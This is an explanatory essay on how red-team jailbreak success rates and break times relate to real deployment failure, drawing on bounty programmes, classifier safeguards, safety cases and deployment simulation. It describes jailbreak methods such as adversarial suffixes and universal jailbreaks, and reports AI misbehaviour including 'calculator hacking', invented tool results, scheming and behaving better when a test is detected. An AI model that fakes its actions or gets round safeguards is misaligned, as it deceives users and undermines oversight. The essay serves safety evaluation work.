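# Red-Team Discovery Rates and the Probability of Failure in Deployment

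## What a red team measures and what deployment asks

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that searches for inputs on which an AI model fails. Companies that build language models use a red team before each major release. The testers try to get the model to explain how to make a weapon, write malicious code or deceive its user, and the company publishes how often they succeeded. People outside the company often take a low success rate as a sign that the model will behave reliably in deployment.

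*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives a recent example of such a figure. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past each one's refusals and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The skilled testers could not reliably jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a hospital choosing a model for its patient helpline reads this result. Can it conclude that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are reliable?

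### What counts as a failure

A failure is defined by an input, an output and a judge. The input is everything the model receives, including the earlier turns of a conversation. The output is what the model writes or does in response, and the judge decides whether it is a failure. Language models normally pick their words by sampling, so the same input can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Each input x therefore has an elicitation probability q(x), the probability that the model's output on x is a failure.

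Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes a response and a prompt and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model. The paper distinguishes the judge from the criterion it approximates, such as what an expert would decide after reading the company's policy, because testers rarely have direct access to that criterion. A judge can also be exact but useless, as in the paper's example of a rule that returns 1 for any response containing the word "hibiscus".

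The choice of judge can change the result a lot. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), eight automated judges scored the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The attack was GCG, in which a program searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a harmful request. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama-2 more vulnerable and another rated Llama-3 more vulnerable, though only the latter difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%).

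All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, mostly refusals. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher had marked as real successes. Some disagreements were plain errors, as when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different views of what counts as harm. Two judges flagged an absurd fake news story about pirates as violence, and two others let it pass as parody.

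### From attempts to rates

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that a judge scores as model failures. A discovery rate more broadly measures how often or how quickly a red team finds failures, per attempt or per hour of work. Some researchers count only new failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines discovery rate as unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. By that definition, a team that finds one vulnerability and then runs a thousand successful variations of the same attack has a high attack success rate but only one discovery.

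Neither number depends on the model alone. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an observed harm rate also depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who is attacking, and with what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Wan and colleagues, for example, also tried an attack that edits the model's internals to disable refusal, which is impossible for someone who can reach the model only through a chat window. By every judge's scoring, its success rate was at least 58 percentage points above GCG's on the same models.

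### Three quantities for one model

Let R(x) be the share of a red team's attempts that use input x, and D(x) the share of real traffic that x makes up after release. D is the deployment distribution. Three quantities then describe how the same model fails:

- the failure rate on the red team's own inputs, Σ R(x)·q(x);
- the deployment failure probability for a single input, Σ D(x)·q(x);
- the worst case, the largest q(x) over every input the model could receive.

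The sums run over all inputs and use the same elicitation probabilities, but with different weights. If the judge grades severity instead of returning yes or no, the worst case becomes the most harmful thing the model does on any input, however rare.

An attack success rate estimates the red-team sum. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the rate as an estimate of a quantity for a population of attacks defined by the threat model. More attempts reduce the error in estimating that quantity, but they don't bring the estimate closer to the deployment sum, because they come from the same population.

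Three invented models show how far apart the quantities can lie.

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request unless the request is followed by a particular forty-character nonsense string. A red team finds the string, adds it to 1,000 harmful requests, and the model complies with 900 of them. The attack success rate is 90%, and the worst-case rate is at least that high. No user ever types the string, so the probability of failure in deployment is practically zero.

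Now suppose testers make 50,000 attempts on another model, all about weapons and malware, and it never fails. But the model always misplaces the decimal point when a parent asks for a dose of children's fever syrup and mixes pounds with kilograms in a particular way, which happens in one message in ten million. The attack success rate is zero, the deployment failure probability is 1 in 10 million per message, and the worst case is an ordinary request on which the model always fails.

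A red team finds no failures in a third model because every tester writes in English. In Swahili, which makes up 5% of the model's traffic, it gives dangerous answers to 2% of messages, so one deployed message in a thousand fails. In practice, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the harms that testing misses are mainly in non-English languages and non-Western settings. The paper uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model covers and the population that receives the system.

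The worst case can never be smaller than the other two, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Showing that q(x) is tiny for every input would therefore answer the hospital's question, whatever its patients type, but nobody can show this for a current language model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Checking inputs one at a time is a poor substitute, because q can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to reword harmful queries 25 times and found that a new wording with the same meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a model that refuses one phrasing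 may not refuse another.

### At least one failure in N inputs

How much does a fault that appears once in ten million messages matter? Suppose the inputs are independent draws from the deployment distribution and each one fails with probability p. One input passes with probability 1 − p. All N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of failures is p × N. For the model that gets the syrup dose wrong, p is 1 in 10 million:

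| Inputs (N) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

If a model gives a wrong dose in one of every 10 million messages, a service that handles 100 million messages a day should expect about ten wrong doses a day. A developer who samples 100,000 messages from the same traffic before release and checks every answer has about a 1% chance of seeing even one.

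These volumes are realistic. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, reports that ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that rate, the same fault would produce some 250 failures a day, or about one every six minutes.

The judge's errors add to the problem when failures are this rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the test on 100,000 messages is expected to produce ten false alarms and 0.01 real failures. Someone has to read all ten, and a developer who finds the first nine harmless may not check the tenth carefully.

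Treating inputs as independent is a simplification. Suppose the syrup question comes from a pharmacy's website that sends it in batches of a hundred identical messages. The expected number of failures is still ten a day, because expected counts add up whether or not the inputs are independent. But the failures now come in clusters. On roughly nine days in ten there are none, and on the remaining day about a hundred people get the wrong dose.

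The failure probability p also depends on which prompts it is measured on. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same product, query volume times failure probability, to forecast incidents at deployment scale. Its failure probability is an average over 90 test prompts, so the forecast applies to users who send those prompts in equal numbers and is a guess for any other mix.

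The formula also applies to repeated attempts at a single input, which are independent if the tester samples afresh each time. An attack with a one-in-a-million chance of working on each try will probably go unnoticed in several thousand tries, but has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives this as a reason why evaluations on thousands of examples can miss behaviors that will appear across billions of daily queries. Attack success rates also rise with the number of attempts in studies that count a request as broken if any attempt works. Under that rule, an input with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 1% chance of being counted as broken after one attempt and a 63% chance after a hundred.

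The formula also shows why red teams are worth paying. Testers do not have to sample from traffic, so one who suspects that the model handles units badly can spend the day on dosage questions. Perhaps one attempt in a thousand will then hit the fault, instead of one in ten million. Three thousand such attempts give a 95% chance of finding it, whereas random sampling would need about 30 million, ten thousand times as many. A red team without a good guess about where to look can work for months on weapons questions and never ask about the syrup.

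### Training on what the red team finds

Developers count a red team's findings and also use them for training. In adversarial training, they search for inputs on which the model fails, label the failures, train the model on them, and send the testers back to attack the new version. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used this method at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier. The researchers added the passages to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process with automatic paraphrases and then with a tool that showed contractors which words to change. With the tool, a contractor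 needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one.

In this loop, developers train the classifier on the failures that testers find, then measure how long the testers need to find the next one. An increase from thirteen minutes to twenty-six could mean that the classifier now recognises injuries better in general, or that it has learned to handle the kinds of examples these contractors tend to write. The time alone can't distinguish between the two. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider pattern as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers need concrete examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones.

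### Four answers to the hospital

One view is that a model that withstands people who are trying to make it fail will seldom fail for people who are not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that developers should estimate failure rates on inputs that resemble real use, because prompts chosen for difficulty give little information about how often failures occur. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare harms no fixed set of test prompts of feasible size can certify safety, since n inputs without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/n. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, the goal is what Ziegler and colleagues call high-stakes reliability, and some researchers would accept only tests by an adversary much stronger than anyone the model will meet after release.

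Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions: whether training on the failures people find also removes the ones they miss, and whether anyone can estimate the probability of a failure nobody has yet seen.

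## The case that a model which is hard to break is reliable

A professional tester tries all day to make a model fail, knows what worked on earlier models, and often earns a bonus for each success. A patient using a hospital's chat helpline has neither the skill nor the wish to make the model fail. If the tester almost never succeeds, the patient should see failures even more rarely. Anyone who reads a low discovery rate as a sign of reliability relies on some version of this argument.

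In the previous section's sums, the red-team rate is an upper bound on the deployment failure probability as long as testers pick inputs with higher elicitation probabilities than users do. This bound is valuable because measuring very low failure rates by counting failures is expensive. To be fairly sure of catching the syrup-dose fault, a developer would have to check about 30 million randomly sampled messages, which would cost far more than a few hundred testers.

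Developers can also track how much effort it takes to break a model from one version to the next. For example, contractors needed twice as long to fool Redwood's classifier after adversarial training. Even when testers find nothing, the developer can record how long they tried.

### Hours per break

Anthropic has published some of the largest measurements of this kind, for a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers are separate models that screen what users send and what the main model writes, and block exchanges that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution".

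*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a domain. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of what an unguarded model reveals, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

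The researchers used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it. The prototype was hard to break but of little practical use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chat service.

Anthropic then let the public try to break the system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post about the same project, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in February 2025 trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

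Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and finding none in 4,720 are compatible with systems of equal strength, even before allowing for the different questions. If such jailbreaks turned up at random once per 3,700 hours on average, a programme of 4,720 hours would still end without one more than a quarter of the time.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems by discovery rate. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

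| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| A cheap screen, then a stronger classifier for flagged exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| The production system, with a screen that reads the main model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

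The production system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and testers spent about 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. It was both harder to break and far less irritating to ordinary users than the 2025 prototype, which is good evidence that a model which is hard to break is reliable.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the last row rests on one vulnerability. If the production system had been as weak as the system in the first row, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Finding only one is stronger evidence of improvement because similar testers found 13 in the older system, so they were evidently able to find vulnerabilities. But the systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty payments partway through the series.

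The UK government's AI Security Institute has also published figures on the effort needed to break models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. The time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, between two models released six months apart. They broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, they needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

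These times depend heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The Institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. The hospital can therefore conclude from a seven-hour break time for biology that the developer defended biology well, but that time is weak evidence about how the same model handles prescriptions, which the developer may have put much less work into.

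### Success after k attempts

System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, sometimes give attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If a is the success rate for one attempt, the rate after k independent attempts at one input is 1 − (1 − a)^k, as in the previous section. This formula is wrong when a is an average over many different requests.

Three hypothetical models are each tested on the same 100 harmful requests. Each model has an average one-attempt success rate of 5%, and every new attempt is a fresh sample.

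| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Ten requests work half the time, the rest never | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Five requests always work, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The formula gives the first row whichever model the attacker faces. When q is averaged across requests, the formula never underestimates the k-attempt rate for fresh samples like these, because 1 − (1 − q)^k rises more and more slowly as q grows. A few requests with a high q raise the average a lot but the k-attempt rate only a little.

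Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect when they sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 answers per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% in almost all settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the sampling became more random, although the formula predicts over 99.99% for every setting with a 20% rate. More random sampling lowered the chance of success on many prompts and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, which matter most when an attacker can keep trying.

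Real attackers also learn, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Someone who has failed fifty times may have a much better chance on the fifty-first try than on the first. The formula assumes a constant chance, so it understates this person's overall chance of success. The public challenge fits that pattern, with no complete success in the first five days and four in the next two days. This is weak evidence of learning, because participants had to work through the questions in order and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day.

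Developers who want to report how often attacks succeed within 100 attempts have to make 100 attempts on each request. They also need to say whether the attacker could change tactics between attempts.

### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the most explicit answer to how many hours of red-teaming are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help.

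1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need.
2. Red-team members try to get answers to them. For each member the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent, and adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans.
3. The developer combines the plots into E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a probability distribution, because some people are quicker than others.
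4. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage per success (D), and how much time t attackers are willing to spend, written as a distribution f(t). They also estimate the chance of success after time t, both without AI and with an unguarded model.
5. The developer shifts the unguarded curve to the right by the evasion time. If r requests take r/Q months with an unguarded model that a novice uses at a rate of Q requests per month, then p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).
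6. The yearly risk is a × D × ∫ p(t)·f(t) dt. The developer computes it for the guarded model and for a world without the model, and compares the difference with the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt some attack. Sixty spend one month on it, thirty spend three months, and ten spend a year, for a total of 270 months. Each month adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of success without AI and 2 points with an unguarded model, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The expected number of successes is 0.27 a year without AI and 5.4 with the unguarded model, so the model adds about $5.1 billion of expected damage a year.

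Safeguards use up some of the attackers' time. Suppose each attacker must find one universal jailbreak, and the model then answers everything.

| Time to find the jailbreak | Months left for the attack | Expected successes a year | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 270 | 5.4 | $5.1 billion |
| One week | 245 | 4.9 | $4.6 billion |
| Two months | 130 | 2.6 | $2.3 billion |
| Eleven months | 10 | 0.2 | none |

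A week's delay removes only a tenth of the added damage, because most of the damage comes from people willing to spend months. With an eleven-month delay, attackers would do better to ignore the model. If the developer's threshold is $1 billion a year, only the last row passes.

Seven hours of expert time looks small next to the figures in this table, at less than one working day. The figures for Anthropic's production system are harder to place. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, less than a working week, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours, or about eleven months of full-time work. The first figure describes a rare talent or a lucky guess, and the second describes an average tester if all are equally good. The developer's conclusion depends on which figure they use. Clymer and colleagues avoid having to choose by keeping a separate curve for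 each tester, since most of the curves would stay at zero for the whole test.

The table also assumes that everyone searches alone. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next attacker doesn't need to search. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue red-teaming after release, watch for published attacks, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took about three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, which leaves time for the fix. They leave open what to do about harms that take only days and concede that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

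### What the inference assumes

The effort testers need to break a model predicts the effort attackers will need only if the testers are at least as skilled, numerous and persistent as the attackers, and if the judge can recognise a break.

Ability is the easiest assumption to defend. Clymer and colleagues claim only that the average tester is more competent than the average novice, and they support this by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying them well for success. They also forbid training on the red team's queries beyond routine patching, so that the safeguards do not become specially adapted to these testers. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its experts spent. The assumption can fail against better attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row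 of Anthropic's comparison, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The number of users is more of a problem. Suppose a break takes 3,700 hours of searching on average, as in the public challenge. If 10,000 curious users each search for one hour, they will find between two and three breaks on average, even if none of them is especially skilled or persistent. A popular service can easily have that many such users, and only one of them needs to share a break for others to use it.

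Bounties also limit how far participants push an attack. Sharma and colleagues paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and they note that participants might have found more powerful attacks with a larger incentive. But the public challenge was easier in some ways than a real attack. Anthropic points out that participants got immediate grades, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week.

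Judges made mistakes in both programmes. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest bounty reports mostly exploited the way the grader awarded points and did little to get around the classifiers, so the reported successes probably overstate what an attacker would have learned. In the public challenge, Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of gradings would have come out differently on a rerun. One bounty report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had raised an alarm. A user can exploit an error like that as easily as a weakness in the classifier, so testers need access to the finished product. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.

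### Objections and replies

Success rates from different studies often do not support the comparisons people draw from them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each measurement is valid. In a study they cite, one attack method scored 89% and a rival 31% on the same model, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. In their own test, they sent each request unaltered to an older Llama model 50 times, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged a success. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

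Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose both models fail on half of a red team's attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The measured attack success rates are then 46% and 60%, so the first model seems clearly safer even though both fail equally often.

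Someone who defends effort measures can accept all of this and hold the procedure fixed, using the same requests, the same number of attempts, a similar pool of testers, and a judge whose error rates the developer has checked separately on each version. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend much of this. Measuring hours to a universal jailbreak also avoids the problem of comparing one attempt with 392, because it counts the tester's time however many attempts they make. This is a good reply, but it requires stricter controls than the published comparisons show. Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments between systems, and the UK AI Security Institute's two break times come from one pair of models.

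Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to Anthropic's bounty because even a partial jailbreak, which works on only some of the questions, would reveal worrying gaps. For weapons, the reply is that an attacker must get many steps right. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which the most successful tester gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time. If a project required detailed answers at ten independent steps, such an attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This reply does not apply to a hospital, where one wrong dose can hurt someone even if nobody has a universal jailbreak.

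The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a more general worry, that dangerous behaviour can remain in a model after testers have stopped finding it. Defenders of effort measures can reply that attackers have to search too. If hundreds of paid people needed 1,736 hours to find one serious vulnerability, a criminal will probably need a long time to find the next one, and a developer who keeps paying for reports after release has a fair chance of hearing about it first.

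This reply works for failures that somebody has to look for, but not for faults like the wrong syrup dose, which parents run into without looking.

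## The case for measuring failures on deployment-like inputs

Failures like a wrong syrup dose turn up in ordinary messages, so a developer can look for them by reading a random sample of those messages instead of paying attackers. The failure rate in that sample directly estimates the probability of failure in deployment.

### How test prompts differ from real messages

Testers pick inputs because they expect the model to fail on them. OpenAI, for example, publishes each new model's results on "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 Thinking produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of the challenging prompts on that subject. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 0.039% of replies in real conversations. The rate on the challenging prompts is almost 150 times higher because OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

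A developer could correct for this gap by dividing every test result by 150, but only if the gap stayed constant. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the challenging hate prompts fell nearly eightfold, from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell by about half, from 38 to 18 per 100,000. A set of selected prompts doesn't reflect how often users send each kind, so a large improvement on the set can come from requests that hardly anyone makes.

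Selected prompts also cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. After its release in November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and was not tracking it when the model was released.

Test sets also tend to be small. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 for scheming, which means covertly working against its instructions, and most of their tests had about 300 examples each. A sample of that size has only a 3% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

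Finally, test inputs are often recognizable as tests. A model that detects this may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers were already arguing about the same choice in the 1990s. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the two approaches debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester looks for inputs that are likely to make a program fail, such as extreme values, and a programmer fixes whatever turns up. An operational tester draws inputs at random from the distribution the program will meet in use and waits for failures to appear.

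Developers who followed a method called Cleanroom largely gave up debug testing, but the idea of doing so disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software. Case studies had not settled which approach was better, so Frankl and colleagues compared the two mathematically. They asked which one leaves a program more reliable after the same number of tests, if the programmer fixes every failure that the tests reveal.

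In their model, a program has several faults, each of which affects a set of inputs that one change would repair. (They avoid the word "fault" and speak of "failure regions", because two programmers can repair the same failure in different ways.) Fault i has a failure rate fᵢ, the chance that a random input from real use triggers it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the chance that one debug test triggers it. A fault survives T operational tests with probability (1 − fᵢ)^T and T debug tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T. If it survives, it adds fᵢ to the failure probability after release. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore:

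- operational testing: Σ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)^T
- debug testing: Σ fᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

With only one fault, debug testing is better whenever d is larger than f. If the two kinds of test cost different amounts, debug testing is better when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is larger than f times the number of operational tests it allows. For the syrup fault, debug testing could still be better even if an attempt by a tester with a good hunch cost nearly 10,000 times as much as checking a random message.

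When a program has several faults, finding and fixing some of them may not make it noticeably more reliable. Suppose a model writes malware if the request arrives in an obscure cipher, which happens in one message in 100 million. It also claims to have checked a source it never opened in one reply in 500. The red team triggers the cipher fault once in every 100 attempts and never triggers the other. After 1,000 attempts, the testers have almost certainly found the cipher fault and the developer has fixed it, but the model still fails in one reply in 500. A thousand random conversations would have had an 86% chance of exposing the false claims. Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare".

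Even a debug tester with good instincts can do worse than someone testing on deployment-like inputs. In one of their examples, a program has a large fault that affects 1 input in 100 and five small ones that affect 1 in 1,000 each, for a total failure probability of 0.015. Reducing that to 0.01 requires fixing either the large fault or all five small ones, and the tester has six tests. The debug tester aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each small one but only a 1% chance of finding the large one.

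| | Six random tests | Six aimed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one fault | 9% | 97% |
| Expected failure probability afterwards | 0.0144 | 0.0124 |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The debug tester nearly always finds a fault and does slightly better on average, but is less likely to reach the goal because only one of the six aimed tests could find the large fault.

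Which method does better also depends on the number of tests. In another example, one fault affects 1 input in 1,000 and nineteen others affect 1 in 10,000 each. The debug tester is good at finding the large fault but almost never finds the others. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. Operational testing catches up after about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 it has reduced the probability to 0.0007, while debug testing remains at 0.0019. Frankl and colleagues suggest using the two methods at different stages of a project. An AI company could do so by red-teaming until testers run out of good guesses and then sampling real traffic.

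For a program that already fails extremely rarely, random tests will almost never hit a failure, so debug testing is the only way to improve it further. But a debug tester who stops finding failures still doesn't know how often the program will fail in use. Only operational testing can measure that, and it requires an impractical number of tests for extremely reliable software.

The model assumes that the tester notices every failure, and that each fix repairs the whole fault and breaks nothing else. Retraining a language model guarantees neither a complete repair nor the absence of new faults. The model also treats all failures as equally bad, which is hard to accept when one fault produces malware and the other a false claim about a source. Frankl and colleagues point out that a developer can apply the analysis separately to failures of each severity. In the invented example, only the cipher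 fault causes severe failures, so by that analysis the red team did the right thing.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Operational testing requires the deployment distribution, which does not exist before deployment. Companies that run a chat service have a close substitute in the conversations that users had with the previous model. Williams and colleagues use them in a method called Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

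1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, keep the conversation that led up to each message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind, have a language model grade the replies under fixed instructions. The share that it marks as failures is the forecast.
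5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual in safety testing, because it lets other people see whether the forecast was any good.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, covering the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, corporate accounts, and all traffic that reaches the models through other companies' software. These rates therefore do not describe, for example, a hospital helpline built on an OpenAI model.

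Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They scored this second set. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

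OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 times across all forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

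### Is an error of 1.5 times good?

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those of two simpler methods, one of which used the challenging prompts. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremism. No model failed on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 over four models.

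The other method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, so the data did not support the researchers' main registered hypothesis. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

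The researchers emphasise the categories that changed because developers most need to know about those. But nobody knows before release which categories will change. If the simulation predicts that harassment will double, the developer has to decide whether the model has got worse or the forecast is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to trust any single warning.

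To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages then matched the real ones exactly, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay, for example from software that ran the model differently or tools that responded differently. These replay differences caused most of the large errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will write.

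The forecasts also depend on the graders. The researchers used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that misses some failures will miss them both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. None of the 20 categories covers wrong medical doses, though a developer could in principle add one that does, since the method works for any behaviour that a grader can recognise.

### Finding failures nobody was looking for

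Unlike writing a list of tests, replaying a random sample of conversations also doesn't require anyone to guess what will go wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is used in the full range of real situations, however thoroughly a laboratory has tested it.

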